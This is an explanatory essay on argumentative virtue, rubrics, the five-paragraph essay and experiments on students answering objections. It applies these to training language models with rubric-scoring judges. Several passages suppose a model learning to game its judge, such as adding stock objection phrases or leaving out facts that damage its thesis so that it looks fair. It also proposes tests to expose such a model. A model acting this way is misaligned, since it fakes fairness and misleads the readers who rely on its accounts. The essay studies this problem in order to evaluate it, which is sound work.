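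Aristotle also warns that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why people need teachers. The same applies to any kind of training. A student who spends a year answering weak objections gets good at answering weak objections, and a model whose judge accepts perfunctory replies can likewise learn the wrong habit.

### Reliable faculties and good motives

Virtue epistemology, which applies the idea of virtue to thinking and knowing, has two main accounts of intellectual virtue. Ernest Sosa and John Greco treat it as a faculty that reliably leads to the truth, such as good eyesight, memory or reasoning. Linda Zagzebski, James Montmarquet and Jason Baehr treat it as a character trait, such as open-mindedness or intellectual courage, for which a person is partly responsible. Kotzee and colleagues report that, for Baehr, an open-minded person must be disposed to consider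 other standpoints, and must do so out of a love of "epistemic goods", such as an accurate grasp of the matter at hand.

The second account also requires more than good motives. *Arguing as a Virtuous Arguer Would Argue* (Gascón, 2015) quotes Zagzebski's requirement that a virtuous person reliably achieve the virtue's aim. By this standard, someone who sincerely tries to be fair but keeps misreading her opponents isn't fair-minded.

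If virtues are reliable faculties, scoring finished texts is a reasonable way to look for them. A writer who faithfully restates opposing views in enough varied cases has the ability to do so, and nothing else about the writer could show otherwise. But faculties are reliable only under certain conditions, as eyesight is in daylight, so high scores on one kind of prompt are weak evidence about other kinds. Sosa also judges faculties by whether they reliably reach the truth, which nobody can check on conceptual questions. The scores could at most measure reliability at something easier to observe, such as stating a view in a form its supporters accept.

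If virtues require good motives, scores alone can't show whether an AI is fair-minded. Two newspaper columnists might always represent their opponents fairly, one because she wants to understand them and the other because her editor fires columnists who don't. Their columns could be equally fair for years, and might begin to differ only when the editor retires.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Bowell and Kingsbury (2013), in *Virtue and Argument*, point out that a person with an excellent memory may not try to recall what they saw, and that making the effort could itself be a virtue. Similarly, a language model that restates an opposing view well only when a user asks has an ability that it often leaves unused.

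### Does it matter who is arguing?

Informal logicians usually call someone a good arguer for regularly producing good arguments. Since the 2000s, Daniel Cohen and Andrew Aberdein have developed a "virtue argumentation theory" that starts from the arguer. The main virtues Cohen identifies are willingness to engage in argument, listen to others, modify one's own position and question the obvious.

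Bowell and Kingsbury object that an argument's merit doesn't depend on its author's character. If the head of a brewing company argues against raising the drinking age, we should examine his argument, whatever his company stands to gain. Someone who has merely learned to recite a valid syllogism with true premises has still given a good argument. Knowledge is different, since a person who hits on the truth by luck doesn't know it. Bowell and Kingsbury accept that character matters when we take a premise on trust, but they think it has no bearing on whether the premises support the conclusion.

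Bowell and Kingsbury discuss a hard case in which someone argues that Tom probably isn't fluent in German, because he is a New Zealander and only 2% of New Zealanders speak it fluently. Now suppose that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. The premises are still true, but they no longer give us much reason to accept the conclusion. So it matters whether the speaker is someone who would have mentioned Tom's job. They reply that we are using the speaker's character only to assess the unstated premise that nothing unusual about Tom bears on his German.

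Aberdein (2014), in *In Defence of Virtue*, answers that reconstructing and assessing unstated premises is part of assessing the argument. He also distinguishes claiming that a bad arguer's conclusion is false from claiming that the argument fails to support it, and he thinks bad character can often justify the second claim. One of his examples is a 2013 tweet saying that 18 British cabinet ministers were millionaires and would get a £42,000 tax cut the next day. The argument is valid if read charitably, with the added premise that all millionaires would get the cut. But the cut was for people with an income of a million pounds a year, whom the Labour Party had taken to calling millionaires, while the ministers only had assets worth a million pounds. A reader who notices that the account uses a veteran Labour politician's name will find the equivocation sooner.

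This shows that facts about an arguer can help a reader find a fault. But the fault is the double meaning of "millionaire", which would be there even if a Conservative had written the tweet by mistake, so Bowell and Kingsbury seem right about what makes an argument good. The case of Tom is harder for anyone who scores texts. Nothing in the wording reveals the omission, so an honest speaker and a trickster could produce the same sentences, and a judge that doesn't know Tom's job would give both full marks.

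Cohen denies that a good argument produced by accident is as good as one produced by virtue. In a passage Gascón quotes, Cohen says that accidental arguers don't own their arguments in the way that would earn them credit. Gascón finds this hard to defend on the usual standards for arguments, which treat an argument like a chair that we can judge without knowing the carpenter. He resolves this by saying that cogent arguments take skill, and that a virtuously produced argument also requires the right state of mind.

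The point in this debate most relevant to training comes from *Virtue Theories of Argument*, where Aberdein and Cohen (2024) observe that one good argument may be a fluke. Calling it good predicts nothing about its author's later arguments, whereas calling someone a good arguer predicts that they will tend to argue well. A developer can therefore agree with Bowell and Kingsbury about every essay and still need to find out whether the writer is a good arguer.

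### What can a learner do with "be fair-minded"?

Kotzee and colleagues are arguing about schools. Some philosophers want intellectual virtue to be the main intellectual aim of education, and would teach it largely through admirable examples and practice. Kotzee and colleagues imagine a teacher who presents Copernicus, Jenner and Curie as models of intellectual courage and strongly encourages her students to imitate them, but the students don't produce a single courageous thought. She has no further advice for them, since "be courageous" and "be like Curie" don't explain what to do. A ship's captain planning a dangerous voyage likewise needs advice about the passage more than a reminder to be careful.

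Imitating a virtuous person can even be a mistake for someone who isn't one. In another of their examples, a politician who knows that he tends to exaggerate is asked about a policy he doesn't understand. A virtuous politician would admit that he didn't understand it and openly discuss what he did know. If this politician tries to do the same, he will start making things up, so his best option may be to give a curt answer and move on. Similarly, a writer who tends to embellish other people's views may do better to quote them than to try to reconstruct them generously.

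Kotzee and colleagues would rather teach logic, fallacies and common biases, which have explicit standards. Many people think a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A teacher can set an example by avoiding this mistake, but to help her students avoid it she has to use ordinary instruction and explain why two things can't be more probable together than either is alone.

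The ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse had already answered a similar complaint about virtue ethics by saying that each virtue supplies a rule, such as "do what is honest", and each vice supplies a prohibition. *Virtues Suffice for Argument Evaluation* (Aberdein, 2023) extends this to arguing and borrows lists of rules from Juli Thorson and Khameiel Al Tamimi. Many of these rules, such as responding to the major objections or interpreting with charity, would fit easily into a rubric. But Thorson also tells arguers to seek the truth and not victory. A judge can't check whether a writer was seeking the truth in the same way it can check whether an essay responds to a major objection, because someone who only wants to win may have good tactical reasons to write the same paragraph.

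Harvey Siegel, one of the three critics of virtue education, thinks such rules also get the explanation backwards. He is willing to grant that good arguments are the ones a virtuous arguer would make, but says a virtuous arguer would make them because they are good on other grounds. A virtuous arguer responds to a serious objection because ignoring it would leave the conclusion less well supported. If Siegel is right, rubric writers can work out their criteria from what good arguments need, without first finding a fair-minded person to copy.

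In reinforcement learning, the judge has to apply the criterion, and "is fair-minded" is as little help to a judge as to a student. If the judge then favors responses with polite phrases and balanced paragraphs, the policy will learn to produce those.

### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related distinction to AI. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of a model that helps to allocate organs for transplant. The researchers argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing reliably when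 many people use it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the worry behind this a "facsimile problem", meaning that a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

Competence in this sense requires that the right considerations lead to the answer, but it doesn't require Baehr's love of truth. An experimenter can test for it by changing the considerations. Suppose a model reads an argument for banning a pesticide and objects that the supporting study was done only on bees in a laboratory. The experimenter then rewrites the argument to cite good field studies. A model that was responding to the argument should drop the objection, while one that has learned to add a remark about limited evidence may well keep it. If the experimenter instead changes only the arguer's political party, the model's assessment shouldn't change.

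Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose a lack of competence, and confirmatory ones, which look for signs of competence. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, complain that existing tests rely too much on ready-made scenarios that already highlight the moral features. Such a test can't show whether a model would have noticed those features unaided. Asking for a balanced essay is a weak test of fairness for the same reason, since the prompt already tells the model to be balanced. Aristotle would say that the writer was acting at the suggestion of another.

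A further difficulty, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes from the roadmap, is that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. This is less of a problem for fairness in argument, which requires a stable way of arguing but not stable conclusions. A model could defend utilitarianism for one user and attack it for another, and treat the opposing side fairly both times.

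### Is a stable disposition enough?

Defining an argumentative virtue as a stable tendency to argue well keeps something like Aristotle's requirement of a firm character, but drops his requirement that people choose virtuous acts for their own sake. Aristotle and Baehr would both say that such a tendency falls short of virtue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly holds that current language models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

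People who rely on a model's essays lose little by ignoring its motives. They need its next account of an opposing view to be faithful, and if it will be, they gain nothing more from the model also loving truth. Motives matter more for deciding whether someone deserves credit, which is Cohen's concern.

But motives help us predict behaviour. If we know why each columnist is fair, we can guess what each will do when the editor retires. Otherwise, we have to observe them in situations where different motives would lead to different behaviour. The same goes for a model. If it stayed fair in a wide range of such situations, its motives, if it has any, would matter much less in practice. Some doubt would remain, because no set of tests includes every situation.

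A stable disposition can also be a fault, as when a model puts a paragraph beginning "one might object" into everything it writes. Aristotle says that virtue aims at the right amount for the person and the occasion, just as the wrestler Milo needs more food than a beginner. A fair-minded writer may spend pages on a serious objection, a sentence on a weak one, and nothing on objections when giving directions. The writer must consistently succeed in treating other views fairly, but the wording should change with the case.

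It makes more sense to measure how often someone argues fairly, and how far that rate falls when circumstances change, than to require perfection. Mark Alfano, Lauren Olin and John Doris doubt that even people have stable intellectual traits, because irrelevant details of a situation affect our thinking so much. For instance, people are more likely to believe a written claim that is easy to read, and to find a fast talker credible. Few of us would meet Aristotle's demand for an unchangeable character.

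One way to test this is to change the topic. If a model has become fair-minded by practising on free will and utilitarianism, it should also be fair to both sides of a dispute about rent control, where the positions and the usual objections are different. If it isn't, it may have learned something useful, namely which objections philosophers commonly raise against which views, without becoming fair-minded.

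Fairness also shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. A model should be as fair to utilitarians when asked "Is utilitarianism true?" as when asked "My professor says utilitarianism is obviously false. Is she right?" Some rewordings, however, change the task. A user who requests a closing speech for the prosecution wants one side of the case, so a one-sided speech is no evidence of unfairness, although it still shouldn't misquote the defence.

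A third test is whether the behaviour appears when nobody has requested it and no criterion requires it. Suppose a model raises the most serious objection in 90% of essays when asked for objections and in 30% when not asked. The model has the skill but only a weak habit of using it. Aberdein and Cohen make the same contrast about students, who may never use a skill again once they leave the classroom. The test should also include kinds of writing that the rubric never covered, such as a summary of a colleague's proposal for a meeting at which the user hopes to defeat it. If the judge rewarded objections throughout training, the model may have learned to include them in any essay, with or without a request.

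The most revealing cases are those in which fairness weakens the writer's own argument. Fairness usually does an essay little harm, since a writer who chooses a beatable objection and beats it looks both fair and right. To create a case where it does, an experimenter could give a model a thesis to defend and source material containing one obscure fact that damages the thesis, as Tom's job damages the argument about his German. A fair-minded writer would mention the fact and narrow the thesis, but a model that had only learned to look fair might leave it out. A judge that had never seen the source material might well prefer the essay without it. The experimenter would also need cases in which the fact looks damaging but is irrelevant, because otherwise a model that had only learned to concede would pass.

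## Why did many writing teachers turn against rubrics and the five-paragraph essay?

American schools rewarded visible features of good argument long before AI developers did. Examiners have scored students' essays against published criteria for decades, and teachers have had strong reasons to help students meet them. Many observers came to think that students were learning to produce these features without doing the thinking behind them. Some of their evidence counts against particular tests more than against rubrics, and some comes from a single teacher's experience. The evidence is still useful because few other writers have been rewarded in this way for so long.

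### Five paragraphs and where they came from

The critics' favourite example is the five-paragraph essay, also called the five-paragraph theme. *Breaking the Five-Paragraph-Theme Barrier* (Nunnally, 1991) describes the standard version. The first paragraph moves from a general statement to an explicit thesis and announces three supporting points. Each of the next three paragraphs opens with a topic sentence restating one of the points, then develops it. The last paragraph restates the thesis and the points. Quentin Vieregge, a writing teacher who defends the form in LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Essay is Rhetorically Sound*, adds that the introduction usually starts with something to catch the reader's attention and that each middle paragraph ends with a sentence wrapping it up.

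A five-paragraph essay on school uniforms might begin by saying that clothes have always mattered to teenagers, then claim that schools should require uniforms because they save money, reduce bullying and make mornings easier. It would spend a paragraph on each reason and end by repeating all three. Nunnally thinks this is a good way to teach unity and coherence, and it probably is. But a student can plan the whole essay without knowing anything about uniforms or considering why anyone might oppose them.

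Nobody is sure where the five-paragraph essay started. *The History of the Form Revisited* says scholars have asked too rarely, and describes a 2013 article by Matthew Nunes as a welcome exception. Nunes traces the form to theme-writing, an exercise with a long history in English education and classical rhetoric. *Reconceptualizing the Teaching of the Five-Paragraph Essay* (Zhang, 2024) says the form became dominant in English classrooms in the 1950s and still dominates the teaching of English as a foreign language worldwide.

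Janet Emig made an influential early criticism in *The Composing Processes of Twelfth Graders* (1971), for which she asked eight final-year high-school students to compose aloud. They seldom worked in the orderly way that textbooks prescribed. Emig nicknamed the five-paragraph theme the "Fifty-Star Theme" because she thought it so American, though if Nunes is right, it came from England.

### Why tests favoured the form

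*How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) reports that 48 of the 50 states tested students' writing by 2003, and that persuasive writing was the most common kind. Tests on this scale need readers who work fast and agree with one another. For example, *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Wright, 2018) reports that 1,570 readers scored the work of 580,043 students on the 2018 Advanced Placement (AP) exam in English Language, which high-school students take in the hope of earning college credit. Each exam has three essays, so each reader scored about 1,100 essays on average.

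A rubric helps by giving every reader the same few things to look for. *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students* (Martins, 2008) quotes Bob Broad, a critic of rubrics who thinks people invented them mainly for speed, simplicity and agreement. Teachers need speed too. Martins cites an estimate that commenting properly on one paper takes 20 to 40 minutes. At his university in California, an instructor who took on a fifth writing class would have 135 students, so commenting on a single assignment would take 45 to 90 hours.

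The five-paragraph form saves more time because it always puts the thesis and the reasons in the same places. In Sawchuk's *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay History?* (2016), the Harvard education professor Catherine Snow explains that it gave teachers comparable structures to grade and helped students respond to prompts under time pressure. Bowles, in *The Five Paragraph Theme Teaches Beyond the Test*, remembers learning a looser version from an excellent teacher, who told students to say what they were going to say, say it, and say what they had said. Students were supposed to adapt this to the task. Bowles thinks the growth of high-stakes testing often turned the form into a rigid formula.

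Teachers also had reasons other than testing to use the five-paragraph essay. Steve Graham, who has studied writing instruction for more than 30 years, told Sawchuk that many teachers had little training in how to teach writing and used the form because they had learned it as students. *Learning to teach the five-paragraph theme* examines why Leigh, a new teacher, taught it to her eighth-grade class. The researchers looked at her state's test, which rewarded the form, as well as her fragmented training and the mentor and committee who supervised her.

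### Top marks without evidence

George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, did the most detailed study of how state tests affected teaching. He and his assistants examined the writing tests in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas, states he chose because their tests differed. More than 350 people took part, including teachers and administrators from six districts in each state.

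In Illinois, students had 40 minutes to respond to a prompt that gave them no information about the topic. For a typical Texas prompt, students had to take a position on whether all teenagers should do a year of unpaid community service after high school, and support it with "convincing reasons". The prompt included no facts about such schemes, so students who knew nothing about them could only make general remarks.

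The scoring criteria in both states called for "elaboration" and "support". To find out what the states meant by these terms, Hillocks read the benchmark papers, sample essays that show scorers what each mark looks like. Few of the highest-scoring papers contained any evidence. New York, by contrast, gave students texts to write about for three of their four essays and told them to include evidence. Kentucky had no timed essay of this kind. Its students chose their own topics and had a year or more to build a portfolio, which had to include work from subjects other than English.

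Hillocks uses "evidence" to mean something relevant that other people can verify. He also wants students to explain why it supports the claim, and gives an example from a Chicago high school. Students had a sketch of a hanged man and a suicide note, and had to work out what had happened. Most concentrated on the note. One boy noticed that the man's feet were well above the stool he had supposedly stood on, and explained to his group why this ruled out suicide. Everyone could check his reasoning against the sketch. Students can't argue this way when a test gives them nothing to examine.

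Hillocks has strong evidence of what the tests rewarded, because anyone can read the benchmark papers, but it is harder to establish what students learned from the tests. Hillocks says that students in New York and Kentucky are likely to learn that evidence matters, while students in Illinois and Texas are likely to learn how to leave it out. He told Education Week (2001) that teachers in certain states taught the "infamous" five-paragraph essay because of the test. Tim Newfields, who reviewed Hillocks's book on the study for JALT, a language teachers' association in Japan, finds this too simple, since it is very hard to get most teachers in a school to change what they do. Still, the states did reward different things, and it would be surprising if that had no effect on teaching.

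In ASCD's *Beyond the Five-Paragraph Essay* (2014), a former high-school teacher describes how the formula affected her class's essays on Zora Neale Hurston's novel *Their Eyes Were Watching God*. One student, Brandon, thought he might have to change his thesis because he had five or six examples and needed only three. Another, Susan, couldn't find enough examples but didn't want to revise her thesis because she had already written the introduction. The class had argued about the novel's ending and the main character's choices, but none of this appeared in the essays. One teacher's recollection can't show how common this is. Still, these students had clearly thought about the book, so a lack of ideas probably doesn't explain their empty essays.

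*Assessment as learning* (Torrance, 2007) reports similar behaviour well beyond English classes, across academic and vocational courses, workplace training and adult education. Clear criteria made it easier for teachers to coach students, set practice tasks and give feedback, which raised achievement. But they also encouraged people to treat meeting the criteria as the whole purpose of the course. Torrance calls this "criteria compliance" and says it was replacing learning. On his account, better results don't show whether students learned more or only complied more closely.

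### What a list of criteria misses

A more basic objection applies even when nobody tries to exploit the rubric. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepts that standardised scoring makes readers agree more often, but denies that standardised writing is good writing. Two readers who both count transition words will give almost identical scores, whether or not transition words make an essay better. Mabry worries that a high score then measures how well the student complied with the rubric.

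Martins recounts a case from Maja Wilson, a high-school teacher who wants schools to give up rubrics. Wilson read an essay by one of her students, Krystal, with excitement and admiration, but it would have scored very low on two widely used rubrics. This single case can't show whether the rubrics left out something valuable or Wilson was a generous reader of a student she knew.

Broad looked more systematically for what rubrics omit. For *What We Really Value* (2003), he studied college writing instructors' discussions as they decided which students' work should pass, and listed every consideration that influenced them. He found dozens, far more than a normal rubric contains. Some, such as how much a student seemed to have learned, weren't properties of the text.

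In a 2009 article on preset criteria, the Australian education researcher Royce Sadler gave reasons to doubt that longer rubrics would solve the problem. An experienced marker may recognise that a piece of work is outstanding even though it doesn't score especially well on the separate criteria, or find a piece mediocre even though it scores well. Markers also notice important qualities in a particular piece that they wouldn't have thought to list beforehand. According to Sadler, no list of criteria can determine in advance how good every possible piece of work is.

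This criticism applies directly to rubrics that add up points. A weighted sum gives a serious, well-answered objection the same points in every essay, but how much the objection is worth depends on the rest of the essay. It adds very little to a defence of a claim that hardly anyone would deny. Someone could add a criterion for this case, but there will be other cases that nobody foresaw.

Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, showed how badly scoring can go wrong when no person reads the essay. In 2014 he and several students wrote a program that took up to three keywords and produced a grammatical essay of pompous nonsense. A commercial scoring program gave one of these essays, about privacy, 5.4 out of 6. The nonsense was long and had rare words and complex sentences, which are often signs of a good essay when the writer is trying to make sense. The result is evidence about the scoring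 software of the time. Human readers would have noticed the nonsense at once, as would a capable language model today.

### The counterargument paragraph and the sophistication point

Many teachers try to improve the five-paragraph essay by having students use one paragraph to raise an objection and reply to it. Students then write the paragraph because the plan includes it, even if no objection has occurred to them, and they can simply pick whichever objection is easiest to answer.

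The College Board, which runs the AP exams, has tried to reward complex thinking without rewarding such formulas. Its *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Rubrics* (2019) introduced a point for "sophistication", and readers now score each essay out of six. One point is for the thesis, up to four are for evidence and commentary, and the last is for sophistication. As College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2024) explains, students can earn the sophistication point in any of four ways:

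- consistently exploring the complexities or tensions in an issue
- placing an argument in a broader context to bring out its implications or limitations
- making rhetorical choices that consistently strengthen the argument
- writing in a consistently vivid and persuasive style

Under the guidelines, readers also don't award the point to an essay that only hints at other views with phrases like "While some may argue that...". The sophistication has to be part of the argument, "not merely a phrase or reference". A phrase like "While some may argue" is a virtue template, meaning wording that signals an argumentative virtue but that a writer can add without doing the thinking. The College Board had evidently seen enough of these to warn readers about them.

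An exam reader who scored the 2026 argument essays writes in Perfection Learning's *AP Reader Reflection 2026 FRQ 3 Argument* (2026) that many students still included counterarguments, but that these were "often contrived", as if students thought they were compulsory. The scoring guidelines don't require them. Some of the pressure probably comes from test-preparation advice like Fiveable's *Sophistication Point*, which tells students that conceding a fair objection and then rebutting it is the skill that most reliably earns the point. The page also warns that the complexity has to run through the whole essay, but "concede, then rebut" is much easier to remember and practise.

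The exam reader suggests five reasons to include a counterargument. It can win the reader's trust, disarm the opposition, show that the thesis survives a challenge, make the writer look fair and mature, or lead the writer to refine or change their position. Only the last involves learning from the objection. A student could achieve most of the others by choosing an objection that was easy to beat.

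The exam's chief readers, who report on each year's essays, have found formulas in almost every part of them. Wright complained in 2018 of "pre-packaged" responses to a speech by Madeleine Albright. Students had learned an opening sentence with slots for the date, speaker, audience, purpose and three rhetorical choices, and then wrote a paragraph on each choice. On another question, about the government's power to take private land for public use, some students with middling essays wrote little more than that the power had good and bad sides and that they thought it was bad, without weighing the two sides. Anokye (2021), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, noticed that students, or perhaps their teachers, seemed to think logical organisation meant using transition words.

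Readers can't always withhold points for a formulaic thesis. In *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, Neal (2025) quotes one that mostly repeats the question and lists imagery, tone shifts and metaphorical language. Neal uses it to illustrate a gap in students' knowledge, but it still earned the thesis point because the criterion was whether a thesis was present.

But a formula doesn't prevent good thinking either. Wright (2017), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, found that many top-scoring essays had three paragraphs of evidence. One of the best applied three parts of a passage about artifice in politics to Donald Trump's campaign tactics. Essays with three separate examples, such as one each from history, literature and the student's own life, tended not to earn the very top scores. This suggests that having three paragraphs mattered less than whether the examples were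 related. Wright still asked teachers for "more freedom and fewer formulas".

The sophistication point remains rare. According to Perfection Learning, about 5% or 6% of students earned it on the argument essay in the rubric's first four years, and about 10% have in the last two. The exam reader attributes the increase partly to students who vary the type of claim they make, for instance by opening with a claim about facts or values and closing with one about what people should do. This may reflect better thinking, but a teacher could explain the pattern in five minutes, so it could become the next formula.

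Readers may have become more generous too. In *Top 5 Takeaways From the 2023 AP Language Exam*, Seidel (2023) recalls that people used to call the point a "unicorn" and admits that experienced readers needed time to adjust to it. She encourages teachers to award it for nuanced ideas in clumsy writing, or for beautiful prose with fairly superficial ideas. In the 2023 scoring, though, she thought students earned it more for nuance than for style. Neal also says that students most often earned it by consistently identifying complexities. In one such essay, on optimism, a student pointed out that women's rights campaigners never expected full equality at once and fought for the vote as a nearer goal.

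Two sample essays from 2024 show how hard it can be to judge sophistication. Both students argue that Americans care too much about possessions, and both earned the thesis point and three of the four points for evidence and commentary. One also earned the sophistication point, partly for observing that social media presents products, rather than experience and community, as the key to a better life. The other didn't, although the student connects possessions to a lack of purpose and weak relationships, and concedes that many Americans are generous with their time and money. A reasonable reader could prefer the second essay. The College Board has made it harder for a stock phrase to earn the sophistication point, but students and teachers can't easily predict the judgments it relies on.

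That unpredictability may also be unfair. In an Inside Higher Ed opinion piece, one writer asks AP scorers to consider ignoring the sophistication point on the grounds that it rewards social polish. If nobody can explain a criterion, it may favour students whose families already write in the way it rewards, although a criterion that anyone can learn to meet is open to formulas.

### The case for formulas

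Defenders of the five-paragraph essay are mostly thinking of beginners. Sawchuk interviewed Mark Anderson, a New York teacher who had worked at a school with a freer approach to writing. Anderson found that this approach tended to fall short for students with disabilities and those with weak spelling and grammar, whereas the five-paragraph form helped them organise their ideas and at least state them clearly. Vieregge quotes a similar argument from David Gugin, who teaches English as a second language, that students who already have a "vessel" can think more about what to put in it.

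Even supporters usually expect students to outgrow the form. Vieregge compares it to scaffolding, an image he takes from the education researcher Susanna Benko, who observed that problems start when nobody takes the scaffolding down. Melissa Mazzaferro, who teaches middle school in Connecticut, told Sawchuk that she uses parts of the form with younger students but used to make older ones throw out five-paragraph college essays and start again. This advice is sensible but rests more on experience than on research. Graham says surprisingly few studies compare the five-paragraph essay with other ways of teaching writing.

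Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein, who wrote a popular textbook of writing templates, defend formulas more boldly. Their *In Teaching Composition, 'Formulaic' Is Not a Four-Letter Word* argues that everyone relies on formulas, whether to write a sonnet or to say "I love you". They agree with critics that the five-paragraph essay is poor, but because this particular formula lets students defend a claim in isolation, as if nobody had ever said anything about the subject. They prefer "they say / I say", in which the writer summarises someone else's argument and then responds to it. Different templates have the writer agree with a view and add something, set out mixed feelings, describe a change of mind, or grant an objection while maintaining the claim.

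Graff and Birkenstein think such templates can lead students to thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had. This is plausible, since a student who has to finish the sentence "At this point you will probably object that..." at least has to look for an objection. They also argue that teaching templates is fairer, because many students don't pick up these moves from reading, and teachers who refuse to spell them out keep academic writing mysterious to everyone who hasn't already learned it.

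Critics of fill-in-the-blank templates reply that they leave students too few decisions. Mark Wiley, a specialist in teaching writing, says that formulas make students settle complicated issues too early and stop exploring them. Graff and Birkenstein answer that writers also use formulas to complicate an issue, such as saying that a problem is far more complicated than it looks and then explaining why. They add that students told to "complicate" their essays often don't know how.

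Both sides have a point. A template can help a student who thinks carefully about how to fill in the blank, but a student can also write the first thing that comes to mind, so for the reader the finished sentence is poor evidence of thought. The template that grants an objection and still maintains the claim also assumes that the objection doesn't defeat the claim, so a student who found the objection convincing would need a different sentence.

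Vieregge gives an example of using a format thoughtfully. His editors sent him detailed instructions for each part of an essay attacking a bad idea about writing, but he wanted to defend the idea, so he couldn't simply follow them. He had to ask what the format was for and which parts would still help him. He thinks students could learn to question the five-paragraph essay in the same way. Neal similarly tells AP teachers to treat models of argument as aids to finding ideas, not as formulas every essay has to follow.

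Rubrics have a similar defence. Martins started using them largely because his students kept asking what he was looking for. He tries to tie each rubric to what the class has discussed, and asks students to respond with their own account of what they did. Controlled evidence is mixed on whether giving students rubrics improves their writing. Andrade's *The effects of instructional rubrics on learning to write* found higher scores on one essay out of three.

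### Bad criteria, high stakes or rubrics themselves?

Hillocks mainly objects to poor criteria and poor test design. New York also scored essays by stated criteria, but it gave students something to reason about and required evidence. Other states could have done the same without abandoning rubrics. The scoring program that was fooled by nonsense essays could also be replaced with a better judge.

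Torrance's complaint is more about incentives. Teachers coach students to meet criteria because qualifications depend on meeting them, and they can coach as much for a well-written criterion as for a bad one. The College Board's guidelines explicitly exclude empty counterarguments, yet contrived ones are still common. Keeping criteria secret would make coaching harder, but students like Martins's would then have to guess what their teacher wanted.

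If Mabry, Sadler and Broad are right to object to rubrics as such, even a carefully written rubric leaves out some of what makes an essay good. This may do little harm when a teacher uses the rubric to start a conversation about a draft, because the teacher can still praise something the rubric omits. It matters much more when the score decides a student's future, because students then have a reason to neglect whatever isn't scored. A teacher can reduce that pressure by grading less and commenting more, but a developer who trains a model on rubric scores can't, because the scores determine how the model changes.

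## Do students argue better when they are asked to answer objections?

Experiments show that students leave objections out of their essays unless asked for them, as teachers expect when they add a counterargument paragraph to the essay plan. The experiments also show that students can think of many more objections when asked. It is harder to say whether the students then argue better. They may mention more objections without answering them well, or give good answers but never let an objection change their conclusion.

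### How seldom people argue against themselves

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve experiments from the 1980s on how people reason about public issues such as school funding and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers picked issues on which common knowledge offers plenty of reasons on both sides. In one experiment, 20 high-school students made a snap judgment and then had 15 minutes to list their thoughts. The researchers asked them to show what good thinking about the issue looks like, not to persuade anyone. The students stopped after about ten minutes, having given on average 3.5 reasons for their own view and 0.7 against it.

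An interviewer then asked each student questions that would fit any topic, pressing for reasons on the other side and for more reasons generally. The students gave another 4.9 reasons against their own view, about seven times as many as they had started with. Perkins divides this gain by the standard deviation of the original scores, which gives an effect size of 4.4. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The figure is so high partly because nearly everyone started close to zero, so the original scores hardly varied. But the students clearly had reasons available that they hadn't looked for.

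To check whether the prompted reasons were just padding, Perkins had the students pick the two strongest reasons on each side. Of the two they picked against their own view, an average of 1.55 were prompted. He concludes that prompting brought out reasons the students thought important. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students had thought of less than one opposing reason on average before prompting, so they had little else to choose from.

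Only three of the 20 students reversed their position. Of the other 17, five changed how confident they were, and four of those became more confident. Keeping the original view can be sensible if a student has considered good reasons on both sides. But a student can also list five opposing reasons on request and give them no weight, and counting the reasons doesn't show which of these happened.

Perkins also tried a much simpler prompt. Another 20 students wrote about one issue as they liked, then were asked to give as many reasons as possible on both sides of a second issue. Reasons against their own view rose from 0.8 to 2.0, an effect size of 1.3, while reasons for it fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5. Some students may have had to rush the second essay. Even so, a single request seems to achieve much less than an interviewer who keeps asking.

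Neither intelligence nor knowing rules of good thinking made up for the lack of a prompt. Among 99 college and graduate students, those who scored higher on a short IQ test gave more reasons for their own view but no more against it. In the interview experiment, Perkins first asked the 20 students for rules of good thinking, and five said to consider pros and cons. The students who offered the most rules gave a smaller share of opposing reasons. This could be chance with so few students, but knowing the rule didn't ensure that students followed it.

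### Courses in seeing the other side

A prompt only helps while somebody is there to give it, so Perkins also tested students before and after several courses, without asking for opposing reasons in either test. The table compares the average number of reasons in three of these courses with the results of the two prompts.

| What the students received | Students | Reasons for own view, before and after | Reasons against own view, before and after |
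|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's questions | 20 | 3.5 → 7.3 | 0.7 → 5.6 |
| Plain request for both sides | 20 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 0.8 → 2.0 |
| Short course in reasoning, 4 weeks | 37 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 2.3 |
| High-school debate class, 2 semesters | 33 | 2.7 → 3.7 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| First year of law school | 41 | 4.1 → 4.2 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

After two semesters, the debate students gave more reasons for their own view but no more against it. This is surprising because their class emphasised both sides of every question, and a debater may have to argue for and against the same proposal in one weekend. Perhaps they had learned to study the other side when a competition might assign it to them, but saw no need to when someone asked what they thought. The law students' small gain could easily be due to chance.

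The researchers designed the short course themselves and taught it in three high schools in 16 lessons of about an hour. Students practised writing reasons against their own positions and criticised arguments by asking whether the reasons were true, relevant and complete. Afterwards they gave nearly twice as many opposing reasons as before, on issues that weren't in the first test. Judges who didn't know which answers were written before the course also rated the later opposing reasons more highly.

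This is the best evidence in Perkins's report that teaching can change what students do unprompted. The course had no control group, but students in the debate class did not improve, which makes it less likely that these students improved merely by growing older or taking the test twice. A bigger worry is that they took the final test in class, supervised by their instructors, after a month spent looking for opposing reasons. That setting may have prompted them to give such reasons, even though the test questions did not.

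### Reading an objection and leaving it out

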